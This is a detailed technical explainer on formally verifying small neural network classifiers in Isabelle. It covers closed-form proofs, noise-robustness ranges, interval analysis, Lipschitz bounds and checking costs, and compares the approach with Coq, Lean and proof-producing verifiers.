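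With a step function, a tiny rounding error can change the output completely. When both inputs of the NOR neuron are about 0.243, its weighted sum is almost zero, and rounding can move it from just above zero to just below. With the binary step, TensorFlow and Isabelle would then disagree, and one would return 0 and the other 1.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) take another approach to rounding in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, where they verify the floating-point program itself. In Brucker and Stell's approach, a user who wants a theorem about exact real numbers to hold for the deployed network has to leave a margin for rounding. For a range of inputs, the user must prove that the winning output stays ahead by more than twice the largest possible difference between the exact and floating-point outputs, and that no step function receives a sum too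 close to its threshold.

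## Proving how the classifier behaves over ranges of inputs

A robustness theorem covers every input in a range, so its proof in Isabelle has to handle pixels whose values aren't fixed. The library does this for the grid network by proving a formula for the outputs. Stell's thesis adds two methods based on intervals for networks whose formula would be too large.

### Why evaluation at points cannot prove robustness

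The grid network takes a list of four pixels as input, x3, x2, x1 and x0, each between 0 (white) and 1 (black). The library does not label the three outputs. If the list gives the pixels of the 2 × 2 image row by row, output 0 means no line, output 1 a horizontal line and output 2 a vertical line.

Suppose that a tester starts with a white image, darkens only x0, and tries the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The network answers "no line" every time, which is right, because a single dark pixel is not a line. Between these values, however, it makes mistakes:

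| x0, with the other pixels white | Class |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3125 | No line |
| Above 0.3125, up to 0.4375 | Horizontal line |
| Above 0.4375, up to 0.5625 | No line |
| Above 0.5625, up to 0.6875 | Vertical line |
| Above 0.6875, up to 1 | No line |

For example, the network classifies an image with one grey pixel of value 0.35 as a horizontal line. Tests in steps of 0.1 would have found both mistakes, but a tester can't know in advance how fine the steps need to be. Testing every possible image is also infeasible, because there are 1,065,353,217 32-bit floats from 0 to 1, and therefore about 10³⁶ possible images with four pixels.

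The usual property to prove is local robustness. The slides *Marabou Tutorial* define it for Marabou, a verifier that works outside any proof assistant. The user chooses an image and a noise level ε, and Marabou searches for a change of at most ε to each pixel that makes another class score at least as high as the original one. If no such change exists, the classifier is robust around that image. In Isabelle, the user proves this directly, and a failed proof does not produce a counterexample.

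### The closed form of the grid network

The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. *Theory Grid_Layers*, the file in the Archive of Formal Proofs that introduces the example, describes this layer's activation function first as the identity and then as the binary step. The binary step must be correct, because it appears in the formula that Isabelle proves. The identity is probably the output layer's activation function.

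The formula is the lemma `grid_closed` in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Grid_Layers_List*. It depends on the pixels only through one number:

s = x3 + 2·x2 + 4·x1 + 8·x0

With y = 2s, and step for the binary step, the outputs are

- output 0 = 1 − step(y − 5) + step(y − 7) − step(y − 9) + step(y − 11) − step(y − 19) + step(y − 21) − step(y − 23) + step(y − 25)
- output 1 = step(y − 5) − step(y − 7) + step(y − 23) − step(y − 25)
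- output 2 = step(y − 9) − step(y − 11) + step(y − 19) − step(y − 21)

The user has to state this formula before Isabelle can prove it. Brucker and Stell probably let the simplifier expand the network and copied the result, since the brackets in their version are nested in an order that few people would choose. The proof is a single call of `auto`, which does roughly the following:

1. It distinguishes the possible lengths of the input list. For any length other than four, both sides are `None`.
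2. For a list of four unknowns, it unfolds the layers and multiplies the unknowns by the weights. Each hidden neuron's sum becomes an expression such as 2·x3 + 4·x2 + 8·x1 + 16·x0 − 5.
3. It replaces the binary step with its definition, "if the sum is at most 0 then 0, else 1".
4. It adds up the terms for each output and checks that they match the formula.

Since step(y − 5) − step(y − 7) equals 1 exactly when y is above 5 and at most 7, the formula amounts to this:

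| s | Output that equals 1 |
|---|---|
| Above 2.5, up to 3.5, or above 11.5, up to 12.5 | Output 1 (horizontal) |
| Above 4.5, up to 5.5, or above 9.5, up to 10.5 | Output 2 (vertical) |
| Anything else | Output 0 (no line) |

Because the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, s is a binary number with the pixels as its digits when every pixel is 0 or 1. Each of the 16 black-and-white images therefore has its own number from 0 to 15. The two horizontal lines have the numbers 3 and 12, and the two vertical lines have 5 and 10. The network in effect looks up the number in a table. It classifies black-and-white images perfectly, but a grey pixel can easily move s to the number of a different image. In the example with x0 = 0.35, s is 2.8, which is close to 3, the number of a horizontal line.

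The formula gives an assessor something to read and criticise, which is more useful here than any single theorem about the network.

### What holds for every input

Brucker and Stell register the closed form as a rule for the simplifier, so later proofs replace the whole network with the formula and never return to the layers. Three facts about all inputs follow:

- The network returns a result exactly when the input list has four entries.
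- The result is always `[1, 0, 0]`, `[0, 1, 0]` or `[0, 0, 1]`, so exactly one class has the output 1.
- The largest output exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

According to the library, the second fact shows that the classification is never ambiguous. To prove it, Isabelle has to consider the different ranges of y. The three outputs always add up to 1, because each step added to one output is subtracted from another. The order of the thresholds then rules out results such as `[1, 1, -1]`.

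These facts hold for all real numbers, including values that no pixel can have. They do not imply that the predicted class is sensible. For example, if all four pixels are light grey (0.2), s is 15 × 0.2 = 3, and the network classifies the image as a horizontal line even though it has no contrast.

The lead of 1 also doesn't indicate robustness. The outputs are `[1, 0, 0]` at s = 2.5 and `[0, 1, 0]` just above it. An input next to this boundary has the same lead as one far from it. For a network with step functions, users have to judge robustness by the distance to the thresholds.

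### How much noise the four line images tolerate

The library proves one range lemma for each of the four line images. In each lemma, every pixel varies independently within its range, and the conclusion gives the exact output. The last two columns are not part of the lemmas, but they show why the lemmas are true:

| Black pixels | Range of black pixels | Range of white pixels | Resulting s | s allowed for the class |
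|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x2 | 0.96 to 1 | 0 to 0.04 | 2.88 to 3.48 | Above 2.5, up to 3.5 |
| x1, x0 | 0.96 to 1 | 0 to 0.04 | 11.52 to 12.12 | Above 11.5, up to 12.5 |
| x3, x1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 | 4.75 to 5.5 | Above 4.5, up to 5.5 |
| x2, x0 | 0.96 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 9.6 to 10.5 | Above 9.5, up to 10.5 |

For the image with x3 and x1 black, 0.05 is the largest noise for which the lemma is true. The two white pixels have weights 2 and 8, so noise of ε can raise s to 5 + 10ε. When ε is 0.05, s can reach 5.5, which still belongs to the class. For any larger ε, the image with x3 = x1 = 1 and x2 = x0 = ε falls outside the class.

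A change of 0.05 is just too large for the image with x2 and x0 black. If both black pixels fade to 0.95, s is 9.5, which is outside the class. This is probably why the library's lemma allows a change of only 0.04 in the black pixels, while the white ones may go up to 0.1. For the two horizontal lines, the limit is 1/24, or about 0.042.

The limits also depend on which values a pixel can take. The lemmas assume that noise can only lighten black pixels and darken white ones. If preprocessing could produce values below 0 or above 1, noise could move s by 15ε in either direction, and the limit for the image with x3 and x1 black would fall from 0.05 to just under 0.033.

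The lemmas with 0.05 and 0.1 leave no margin for rounding errors, because s goes right up to the threshold. Proving the result for a slightly smaller range would leave a margin, so that it also holds for TensorFlow's floating-point version. With noise of 0.04, s stays at least 0.1 below the upper threshold for the image with x3 and x1 black, which is far more than the rounding errors in this network.

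One simplifier call proves each lemma because the assumed ranges keep y on one side of each of the eight thresholds. For x3 and x1, y lies between 9.5 and 11, so the steps at 5, 7 and 9 are 1 and those from 11 upwards are 0. The simplifier can prove these inequalities with its built-in linear arithmetic, so it eliminates every "if" and leaves only `[0, 0, 1]`.

### Images without a line

The library has no range lemmas for the other 12 black-and-white images. It does define a function `range_of`, which gives the range 0 to 0.04 for a white pixel and 0.96 to 1 for a black one, but none of the grid lemmas use it. A general theorem with these ranges would be false. If only x2 is black and the other three pixels rise to 0.04, then

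s = 0.04 + 2 + 0.16 + 0.32 = 2.52

and the network reports a horizontal line. The same happens in reverse when x2 is the only white pixel and the three black ones fade to 0.96, which gives s = 12.48.

The closed form gives the noise level that all 16 images tolerate. The two images just mentioned are the most sensitive, and both keep their class for noise below 1/26, or about 0.0385. A user could therefore prove one theorem for all 16 images with noise of 0.038. The most tolerant image, with only x0 black, tolerates noise of 3/14, or about 0.21, because its class changes only if noise in the three white pixels raises s from 8 to above 9.5.

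### The documentation's adversarial example

The Archive of Formal Proofs entry gives its own example, an image that a person would very likely say has no line but that the network is supposed to classify as a horizontal line. The entry describes the upper right pixel as only light grey, with a value of 0.05.

The closed form does not reproduce this if the other three pixels are purely black or white. A pixel of 0.05 adds at most 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 to s, and the upper right pixel adds only 0.1 if it is x2. Since the other pixels add a whole number and all the thresholds lie halfway between whole numbers, the class is the same as if the grey pixel were white. For example, with the upper left pixel black and the lower two white, s is 1.1 and the network correctly outputs "no line".

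The example could come from an earlier version of the network or from one with a different activation function. The imported model's file name includes "binary-step_linear", which suggests that there were several versions. The general point about adversarial examples still holds for the imported network, but for an example they can check, readers can use x0 = 0.35 on a white image, or the image above with s = 2.52.

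The discrepancy also shows how a user can check any claim about a network's behaviour, including claims in the network's documentation, against the closed form.

### Other ways to measure a small change

The four lemmas limit the change of each pixel separately. For other kinds of noise, the library has a general robustness property named `check`. Its arguments are a distance between inputs, a condition on that distance, a reference input, a prediction function and a relation between two predictions. `check` holds if every input close enough to the reference to meet the condition gets a prediction related to the reference's prediction in the chosen way.

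Brucker and Stell define four distances for this purpose:

- **Hamming distance** counts the pixels that differ, however large the differences are.
- **Manhattan distance** adds up the absolute differences.
- **Average difference** divides the Manhattan distance by the number of pixels.
- **Euclidean distance** is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

The result depends on whether the limit applies to the total change or to each pixel. The image with x3 and x1 black tolerates a Manhattan distance of up to 0.0625, because changing only x0 is the most harmful way to distribute the total change. A limit of 0.05 per pixel allows a total change of up to 0.2.

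The Hamming distance suits inputs that are either on or off, such as the dot-matrix digits that Brucker and Stell classify in their 2023 paper. A Hamming distance of 1 would correspond to one faulty dot. The library has lemmas that reduce a statement about all inputs within a distance of 1, 2 or 3 to statements about replacing that many entries of the list. For a display with n dots, this leaves n images to check for one fault and n(n − 1)/2 more for two.

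The grid network is not robust in this sense, and it should not be, because an image no longer shows a line if one pixel of the line changes from black to white or a third black pixel is added.

### How case splits multiply

Stell calls the approach used for the grid network "closed-form verification" and describes it as symbolic execution, in which Isabelle runs the network on unknowns instead of numbers. The resulting formula is exact but can become very large.

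The activation function causes this. Each step neuron adds a condition that can be true or false, so n neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations. ReLU, which returns 0 for negative arguments and leaves positive ones unchanged, has the same effect. With ReLU, each combination also has its own linear formula for the outputs, so the user can't simply look up a constant.

The grid network has 16 hidden neurons and therefore up to 65,536 combinations. Its closed form contains only eight different steps, because the remaining neurons cancel, coincide or have weight zero. This leaves 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Each step compares the same number y with a different threshold, and if y is greater than 25, it is also greater than 5. Only nine combinations can therefore occur: one for each gap between neighboring thresholds, one below the lowest threshold and one above the highest.

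Most networks are less convenient. If 16 neurons each use a different weighted sum of four inputs, their boundaries can divide the space of inputs into as many as

1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517

regions, where the terms count the ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 16 neurons. With further layers, the boundaries of later neurons depend on the region of the earlier ones. Three layers of 16 ReLU neurons have 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 281 trillion. Most of them are impossible, but a proof method has to find that out.

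A narrow input range settles many conditions in advance. In the four range lemmas it settles all of them, so no case split is needed. If k of the n conditions remain open, Isabelle has to check up to 2ᵏ cases instead of 2ⁿ. Local robustness is therefore usually easier to prove than a statement about all inputs, such as the claim that exactly one class has the output 1.

Networks without such activation functions avoid the problem. The compass network is affine, so its closed form has no cases at all.

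### Interval analysis

Interval analysis never splits cases. It runs the network with interval arithmetic, which uses these rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- w · [a, b] = [wa, wb] if w is at least 0, and [wb, wa] if w is negative
- φ([a, b]) = [φ(a), φ(b)] if φ never decreases, as with the identity, the binary step and ReLU

One pass through the layers gives a range for each output and takes about twice as much computation as evaluating the network at a single point.

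This is useful in a proof only if the ranges are guaranteed to contain the true outputs. Let f be the network and F its interval version. Stell proves two properties of neural network computations from which the guarantee follows:

1. **Interval extension.** For a range that contains only the point x, F gives exactly f(x).
2. **Inclusion isotonicity.** If a range X lies inside a range Y, then F(X) lies inside F(Y).

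If x is a point in a range X, the range containing only x lies inside X, so F applied to it lies inside F(X). That result is f(x), so f(x) lies in F(X) for every x in X, which is the soundness theorem. Outside proof assistants, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) have written a system that also computes a range for each output of a network. With Stell's theorem, the guarantee is part of the Isabelle proof.

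The compass network shows how well this works. The library has no range theorems for it, but its weights are available, so readers can repeat the calculation. Suppose that the pixels of the north-west image are noisy, with black pixels between 0.82 and 1 and white ones between 0 and 0.18. For the lowest value of the first hidden neuron, the black pixels with positive weights are 0.82 and the white pixel with a negative weight is 0.18. The three hidden neurons have these ranges:

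| Hidden neuron | Value for the clean image | Range with noise of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.826 | 0.029 to 1.472 |
| Second | 1.177 | 0.917 to 1.576 |
| Third | 1.671 | 1.017 to 1.960 |

From these, interval analysis calculates that output 0, the correct class, is at least 0.865 and that output 3, its closest rival, is at most about 1.04. The two ranges overlap, so the proof fails.

The class is nevertheless safe. The closed form gives the difference between output 0 and output 3 as a single formula in the nine pixels, and the smallest difference in this range is about 0.29. Interval analysis does not show this because it bounds the two outputs separately. The lower bound for output 0 uses the first hidden neuron's lowest value, 0.029, and the upper bound for output 3 uses its highest, 1.472, although no image produces both values at once.

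How much this matters depends on the noise:

| Noise | Output 0 is at least | Output 3 is at most | Interval analysis | True smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.19 | Proves the class | 1.04 |
| 0.18 | 0.87 | 1.04 | Undecided | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.79 | Undecided | −0.37 |

With noise of 0.25, the class can change. Interval analysis returns "undecided" in both of the last two rows, so the user cannot tell from a failure whether the property is false. For this image, the method proves the property for noise up to about 0.165, although the property holds up to about 0.21.

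For the grid network, interval analysis proves the four range lemmas without losing precision, because every step has a definite value. It cannot prove that exactly one class has the output 1. If the pixels range from 0 to 1, each of the eight steps has the range [0, 1]. Adding and subtracting these ranges gives [−3, 5] for output 0 and [−2, 2] for each of the other outputs, although the true values are always 0 or 1.

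### Dividing the range into smaller pieces

Interval refinement reduces the overestimate by cutting the input range into boxes and analysing each one separately. If the property holds in every box, it holds in the whole range. Stell describes interval refinement as a combination of the other two approaches.

In the compass example with noise of 0.18, the true lead is at least 0.29, but the interval bound is −0.17, which is too low by about 0.46. If the user cuts the range of each of the nine pixels in half, the input region splits into 2⁹ = 512 boxes. In each box, the ranges of the hidden neurons are also half as wide, and the error falls to about 0.23. This is less than 0.29, so the bound is positive in every box and the proof succeeds.

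The number of boxes grows quickly near the true limit. With noise of 0.2, the smallest lead is about 0.10, while the error before any splitting is about 0.51. Each pixel's range must be split into six pieces, which makes 6⁹, or about ten million, boxes. A good implementation would need far fewer, because it would first split the boxes that fail and the pixels that contribute most to the error. Beyond noise of 0.21, the property is false, so no number of boxes is enough.

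Uniform cutting is impossible for images with many pixels. Halving every pixel's range once in a 28 × 28 image creates 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Refinement is therefore most useful when there are few inputs or only a few of them vary.

Unlike the closed form, refinement lets users decide how much effort to spend. They can start with a single box and divide it only if the first attempt fails. The closed form is clearly better for the compass network, since one formula covers every noise level. For a network with dozens of ReLU neurons, the formula may be too hard to derive while a few hundred boxes are still practical.

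### Lipschitz bounds

A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant C if the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than C times the distance between x and y. The constant gives robustness bounds directly and is also the reason refinement converges. If the interval rules have such a constant, halving the width of a box halves the upper bound on the width of the result.

The library builds up constants from small parts. Brucker and Stell prove, among other things, that

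- the identity and ReLU have the constant 1,
- adding a constant number or matrix also has the constant 1,
- a neuron with one input, x · w + b, has the constant |w|.

When one function follows another, their constants multiply. For a neuron with several inputs and the identity as its activation function, the constant for Euclidean distance between inputs is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

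The Lipschitz constant of the NOR neuron's weighted sum is √(4.73² + 4.61²), or about 6.6. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 2.27, so it stays positive as long as the inputs are within 2.27 / 6.6, or about 0.34, of the origin. This agrees with the earlier result that the neuron returns 1 when both inputs are 0.24, since that point is also about 0.34 from the origin. For a single weighted sum, the Lipschitz bound is exact.

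The Lipschitz bound loses precision with more layers. In the compass network, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the first layer is about 3.98. The difference between outputs 0 and 3, as a function of the three hidden values, has a Lipschitz constant of 2.37, so the constant for the whole network is at most 3.98 × 2.37, or about 9.4. For the north-west image, output 0 leads by 1.976, so the lead cannot disappear within a distance of 0.209. The closed form gives a larger distance of 0.262.

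The same bound is even weaker for noise in individual pixels. If all nine pixels change by ε, the distance is 3ε, so the Lipschitz bound guarantees the class only for noise just under 0.07, whereas interval analysis reached 0.165. But the user computes the Lipschitz constant only once, and then only needs to know how far ahead the winning output is for each image.

The convergence argument fails for the outputs of the grid network, because the binary step is not Lipschitz continuous. Its output jumps by 1 at the threshold, however small the change in its argument, so no constant is large enough. Interval analysis is still sound for such a network, but any box that contains images on both sides of s = 3.5, for example, gives the range [0, 1] for outputs 0 and 1, however small the box is. Refinement can prove that exactly one class has the output 1 everywhere except in a thin layer of boxes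 along each threshold, and the user needs the closed form for those layers.

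## Checking times and the network sizes they allow

Isabelle repeats the import and every proof whenever it checks a theory from scratch, so running time limits the size of the networks a user can verify. Brucker and Stell give no running times in the introduction, manual or examples of the library's document. Their only comment on speed is that `eval` is often much faster than the alternatives.

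The abstract of Brucker and Stell's 2023 paper contains no times either. Stell calls interval analysis a scalable approximation in the thesis abstract, but does not say how large a network it can handle or how long it takes. Readers who need figures for an import, an evaluation or a range proof will need to check the full texts or measure the times themselves.

### What build times can and cannot show

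Isabelle's build tool checks theories in groups called sessions and reports the elapsed time and processor time for each session. In *Timing for AFP/CakeML_Codegen*, Makarius directs users to a website with the official build results for the Archive of Formal Proofs.

The archive also has a rough convention for session times. Makarius (2017), in *Non-slow AFP sessions*, put the practical upper limit at about one hour of processor time for sessions not classed as slow. Two sessions on differential equations had just left the slow class, and they took 67 and 66 minutes on an old test machine. The convention doesn't show how long the neural network library takes, and it would limit the library's total time only if the library is not classed as slow.

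Even an exact total would give little information about particular networks. In the library's document, Lipschitz continuity takes up 56 pages and the examples about 20. Much of the total may therefore come from general theorems that a user never has to prove again.

A user can measure how long the proofs take by importing the same network once in each proof mode. With `skip`, Isabelle only reads the files and makes the definitions. The extra time with `eval`, `nbe` or `safe` is the time that method takes to prove that the network is well formed. Individual classifications and range lemmas must be timed separately. Anyone can time the 2023 case studies in the same way. Timings should be reported with the processor, memory and Isabelle version.

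### Counting multiplications

Operation counts show how the work grows with network size, though not how many seconds it takes. A dense layer with m inputs and n neurons needs m × n multiplications and m × n additions, because each neuron adds up m products and a bias.

The table compares the library's networks with a common beginner's network for handwritten digits, which is not one of the library's examples. The beginner's network has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels as inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

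| Network | Layer sizes | Multiplications | Weights and biases | Size of the weights in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR | 2-1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Compass | 9-3-4 | 27 + 12 = 39 | 46 | 184 |
| Grid | 4-16-3 | 64 + 48 = 112 | 131 | 524 |
| Handwritten digits | 784-128-10 | 100,352 + 1,280 = 101,632 | 101,770 | 407,080 |

Classifying one image takes about 2,600 times as many multiplications in the digit network as in the compass network. Classifying all 512 black-and-white compass images takes 512 × 39 = 19,968 multiplications, about a fifth of the number needed for a single handwritten digit.

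These counts apply to the list and matrix encodings. In the graph encoding, which repeats the hidden neurons for every output, the digit network takes 10 × (1 + 128 + 100,352) = 1,004,810 calls to the prediction function. Building the graph could take even longer, because Isabelle has to check that none of its 101,642 edges conflicts with an earlier one. Comparing each edge with all the earlier ones would take about 5.2 billion comparisons, versus 903 for the compass network.

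Network size is a poor guide to how much computation a range proof needs. Interval analysis multiplies each weight by two bounds, so one pass through the compass network, which has only 46 parameters, takes 78 multiplications. Halving every pixel's range produces 512 boxes, which take 39,936 multiplications in total. Noise of 0.2 requires about ten million boxes and 786 million multiplications, more than it takes to classify 7,700 handwritten digits.

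If Isabelle builds a closed form by substituting the formula for each hidden neuron into every output without simplifying, the compass network's formula contains 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 products of a pixel and two weights. The digit network's would contain 784 × 128 × 10, or about a million. Simplifying reduces the compass formula to 36 coefficients and four constants because the network is affine. With ReLU in the hidden layer, the digit network's formula would not simplify this way.

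### How exact fractions lengthen

One multiplication in Isabelle is also more work than one in TensorFlow, because exact fractions have no fixed length.

The compass network's weights and biases have denominators of 10⁷, 10⁸ or 10⁹ in the imported definition. For the north-west image, the three hidden neurons return exactly 0.826468387, 1.17703989 and 1.670820194. The first output is then exactly

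1.096693766482075955

or, in lowest terms,

219,338,753,296,415,191 / 200,000,000,000,000,000

TensorFlow keeps only about the first eight of these digits.

Multiplying two fractions takes two whole-number multiplications, and adding them takes three. The program cancels common factors each time. One evaluation of the compass network therefore takes about 39 × 5 = 195 whole-number multiplications and 78 cancellations. The digit network needs about 508,000 multiplications and 203,000 cancellations.

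Cancelling common factors takes time, but without it the numbers would become far too long. A hidden neuron in the digit network adds 784 products and a bias. If each of these 785 terms has the denominator 10⁹, the sum's denominator is 10⁷⁰⁶⁵ when the program never cancels, but never exceeds 10⁹ when it does.

Between layers, the growth is real and cancelling cannot prevent it. Suppose that all weights have nine decimal places, the inputs are whole numbers, and the activation functions are the identity or ReLU:

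| Dense layer | Decimal places in its output, at most | Binary digits in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 60 |
| 3 | 27 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 299 |

The length grows in proportion to the number of layers, which is manageable. The weights stay short, so multiplying a weight by a value from the tenth layer takes roughly ten times as long as by one from the first. Ten layers of equal size then take about 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as long as the first layer alone, instead of 10 times. The time spent cancelling common factors rises faster, because finding them takes more steps for longer numbers and each step takes longer.

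The longest fraction in a sum determines the length of the result, so a few very small weights can slow down a whole layer. A weight near 0.000001 with nine significant digits has 14 decimal places. Some of 100,000 trained weights will probably be this small.

Grey pixels add further digits, because image classifiers often divide each grey value (0 to 255) by 255 and NumPy's `savetxt` writes 19 significant digits by default. The value 1/255 then has 21 decimal places. If the weights have nine places, the hidden neurons' sums can have 30 and the outputs 39. A user can avoid this by training the network on whole numbers from 0 to 255, or by rounding the pixels to three places before either program uses them.

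### The same weights in different versions of Isabelle

The number of digits also depends on the version of Isabelle. In November 2025, Lawrence Paulson reported that the new library no longer passed its checks in the development version. The proof that the imported compass graph equals the hand-written one had failed.

Brucker (2025), in *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, traced the failure to Poly/ML, the ML compiler that Isabelle uses. The four bytes `C5 10 E8 3B` encode the first hidden neuron's bias. Isabelle 2025 converts them to 0.007082077209, while the development version and Isabelle 2025-1 give 0.007082077. Makarius (2025) confirmed that Poly/ML's treatment of real numbers had changed between versions 5.9.1 and 5.9.2, and asked if someone could check whether the new treatment was more or less correct.

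Decoding the bytes by hand gives 15,208,645 / 2³¹, or about 0.00708207720891. The shorter decimal is further from this value but still closer to it than to any other float. The three versions differ in length as follows:

| Conversion | Fraction | Binary digits in numerator and denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle 2025 | 7,082,077,209 / 10¹² | 33 + 40 |
| Isabelle 2025-1 | 7,082,077 / 10⁹ | 23 + 30 |
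| Exact value of the float | 15,208,645 / 2³¹ | 24 + 32 |

With 12 decimal places per weight, the compass network's outputs could have 24 places instead of 18. A time measured with one version may therefore not hold for the next, even on the same machine.

The last row also shows that importing the floats exactly would barely slow the calculation for the compass network. The output denominators would be at most 2⁵⁹, slightly less than the 10¹⁸ of the rounded decimals.

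Brucker regarded the failure as an early warning that had worked as intended, and planned to update the theories with the new values. Users who compare an import with a hand-written network should expect to update their values too after an upgrade.

### Turning weights into terms

Isabelle has to store the weights before it can calculate anything. A four-byte weight becomes a tree of symbols, with one symbol for each binary digit of the whole numbers in it. The weight 41,088,365 / 1,000,000,000 takes 26 symbols for the numerator and 30 for the denominator, plus a few that mark the numbers and the division.

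At about 50 digits per weight, the compass network needs about 2,300 such symbols and the digit network about five million. Each symbol also has an application node that joins it to the rest of the tree.

Decoding the binary file should be quick, since the digit network's file is only 0.4 megabytes. Building the terms, checking their types and making the definitions all require going through millions of symbols in every proof mode. The effort of proving that the network is well formed depends on the number of weights but not on how many digits each weight has.

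Test data can be larger than the network. Each image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so 130 images contain more numbers than the digit network has weights and biases. A test set of 10,000 images would contain 7.84 million numbers, 77 times as many as the network. For a network of this size, a user would therefore import a small selection of images and test the rest outside Isabelle.

A user can put the import in its own session and have Isabelle save the result to disk. Later theories then start from the saved state, and Isabelle repeats the import only when the model, the library or Isabelle itself changes.

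### What generated code saves

The simplifier is slow mainly because the kernel has to justify every replacement. Long multiplication of two 30-digit binary numbers takes up to 30 × 30 = 900 small steps. If the inputs and weights of the digit network are about this long, the multiplications alone take around 90 million steps per image. This is a rough estimate, because Isabelle's rules combine some of these steps and cancelling adds many more. Rewriting is therefore probably impractical for a network of this size, though it works for the small networks in the library.

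`eval` removes this cost, because the processor multiplies such numbers directly. Other costs remain:

- **Importing the network.** The definitions must exist before the code generator can translate them.
- **Translating and compiling.** The program contains every weight, so its source code is at least as long as the list of weights.
- **Exact arithmetic.** The program still cancels fractions, and the numbers still get longer with each layer.
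- **Covering a range.** `eval` speeds up each calculation but does not reduce the number of boxes.

The second delay occurs each time the user calls `eval`, because the method uses a function, `dynamic_holds_conv`, that translates and compiles the program again at every call. For a large network, a hundred separate lemmas about a hundred images would therefore compile the same weights a hundred times. One lemma about a list of those images compiles them once. The library's agreement theorems for whole test files have this form. Its four compass classifications are separate lemmas, but the repeated compilation makes little difference with only 46 parameters.

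`eval` cannot prove a range lemma directly, but it can calculate the bounds in interval analysis because they are specific numbers. The general soundness theorem supplies the rest of the proof. This is a good reason to expect interval proofs to scale further than closed forms, though the expectation is based on how the methods work, not on measurements.

### Demonstrated sizes and likely limits

The library's proofs show that Isabelle can handle the compass network, which has 46 parameters, and the grid network, which has 131. For the grid network, the proofs include a closed form and range lemmas. The library has no series of progressively larger networks, so these sizes do not show where any method fails.

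The operation counts support only cautious inferences. Half a million whole-number multiplications are a small task for a compiled program, so arithmetic is unlikely to prevent `eval` from classifying a handwritten digit. Storing and compiling about 100,000 weights as exact fractions is more likely to cause trouble. For the graph encoding, the billions of possible comparisons would probably be an obstacle even earlier. An experiment with hidden layers of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 neurons could test these predictions if it measured import, compilation and evaluation separately.

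Memory may limit network size before checking time does. Isabelle keeps the terms, their defining theorems and the code equations available for later proofs, and compiling needs more memory. A useful benchmark would therefore record peak memory as well as time.

### A network as one function in Coq

Work with other provers helps to separate the limits of Isabelle from those of the general approach. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) uses a design close to closed-form verification in Coq, a proof assistant like Isabelle but with a different logic. Its verified procedure turns a whole network into a single piecewise affine function, which is a list of regions with an affine formula for each.

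To evaluate the function, Coq searches the list for a region that contains the input and applies that region's formula. Regions may share a boundary, so Coq requires a proof that neighbouring formulas agree there. ReLU has two regions, one for inputs up to 0 and one from 0 upwards, and both formulas give 0 at the boundary.

The example network has two inputs and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron has weights 2.7 and 0 and bias 1, and the second has weights 1 and 0.01 and bias 0.25. Evaluating the network takes four multiplications. For the input (1, 1), the sums are 3.7 and 1.26, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. For (−1, 0), they are −1.7 and −0.75, so both outputs are 0. Each neuron can be on or off, which gives four combinations. The number of regions can grow as quickly as the number of cases in a closed form, so constructing the function may take far more computation than evaluating the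 network layer by layer.

The two systems also accept different networks. Aleksandrov and Völlinger require continuous functions, so their definition covers the compass network but not the grid network, which uses a binary step. Their converter reads the exchange format ONNX and is mostly written in Coq, with a verified core. An import time for their system would therefore include work that Brucker and Stell do in unverified ML code.

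### Executable networks in Lean

The more recent *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids growing fractions by supporting several kinds of arithmetic for the same network. It is a framework for defining, training and verifying networks in Lean 4, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. It represents a network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, which users can interpret with exact real numbers for proofs, 32-bit floats for execution, or intervals for bounds.

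With floats, every number keeps the same length no matter how many layers the network has. The calculation also includes rounding, which Brucker and Stell's exact functions leave out. TorchLean can run some operations on graphics processors through external code, which George and colleagues treat as an interface to outside software and do not count as verified.

TorchLean defines a tensor, a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, as a function from positions to values. This is convenient in proofs, but repeated updates during training build long chains of functions that are slow to evaluate. TorchLean therefore has an operation that rebuilds a tensor as an ordinary array with the same values. The Isabelle library does not have this problem because it never trains or updates the weights.

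The framework supports a much wider range of models than the Isabelle library, including convolutional networks and attention, the mechanism behind language models. George and colleagues compare the framework's programming style with PyTorch's using an example with only two inputs, one ReLU neuron and ten training steps. The list of supported operations gives little indication of how large a network Lean can verify, because running a model and proving a property of it are different tasks.

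### Checking another program's proof

The third design leaves the search to a fast external verifier and only checks its answer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that users can easily confirm an error the verifier has found by running the network on the input in question. If the verifier reports that no error exists, there is no such input to try, so users need a proof that they can check.

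For linear inequalities, such a proof can be a short list of multipliers. Take the NOR neuron with both inputs between 0 and 0.24. If its sum could be zero or less, then 4.73x₁ + 4.61x₂ would be at least 2.27. But multiplying x₁ ≤ 0.24 by 4.73 and x₂ ≤ 0.24 by 4.61 and adding the results gives

4.73x₁ + 4.61x₂ ≤ 2.2416

This is a contradiction, so the sum is always positive. The verifier has to find the multipliers 4.73 and 4.61, while the checker only multiplies, adds and compares. With ReLU neurons, the verifier may have to divide the problem into cases and supply multipliers for each. The checking time then depends on the number of cases in the proof and the size of the network.

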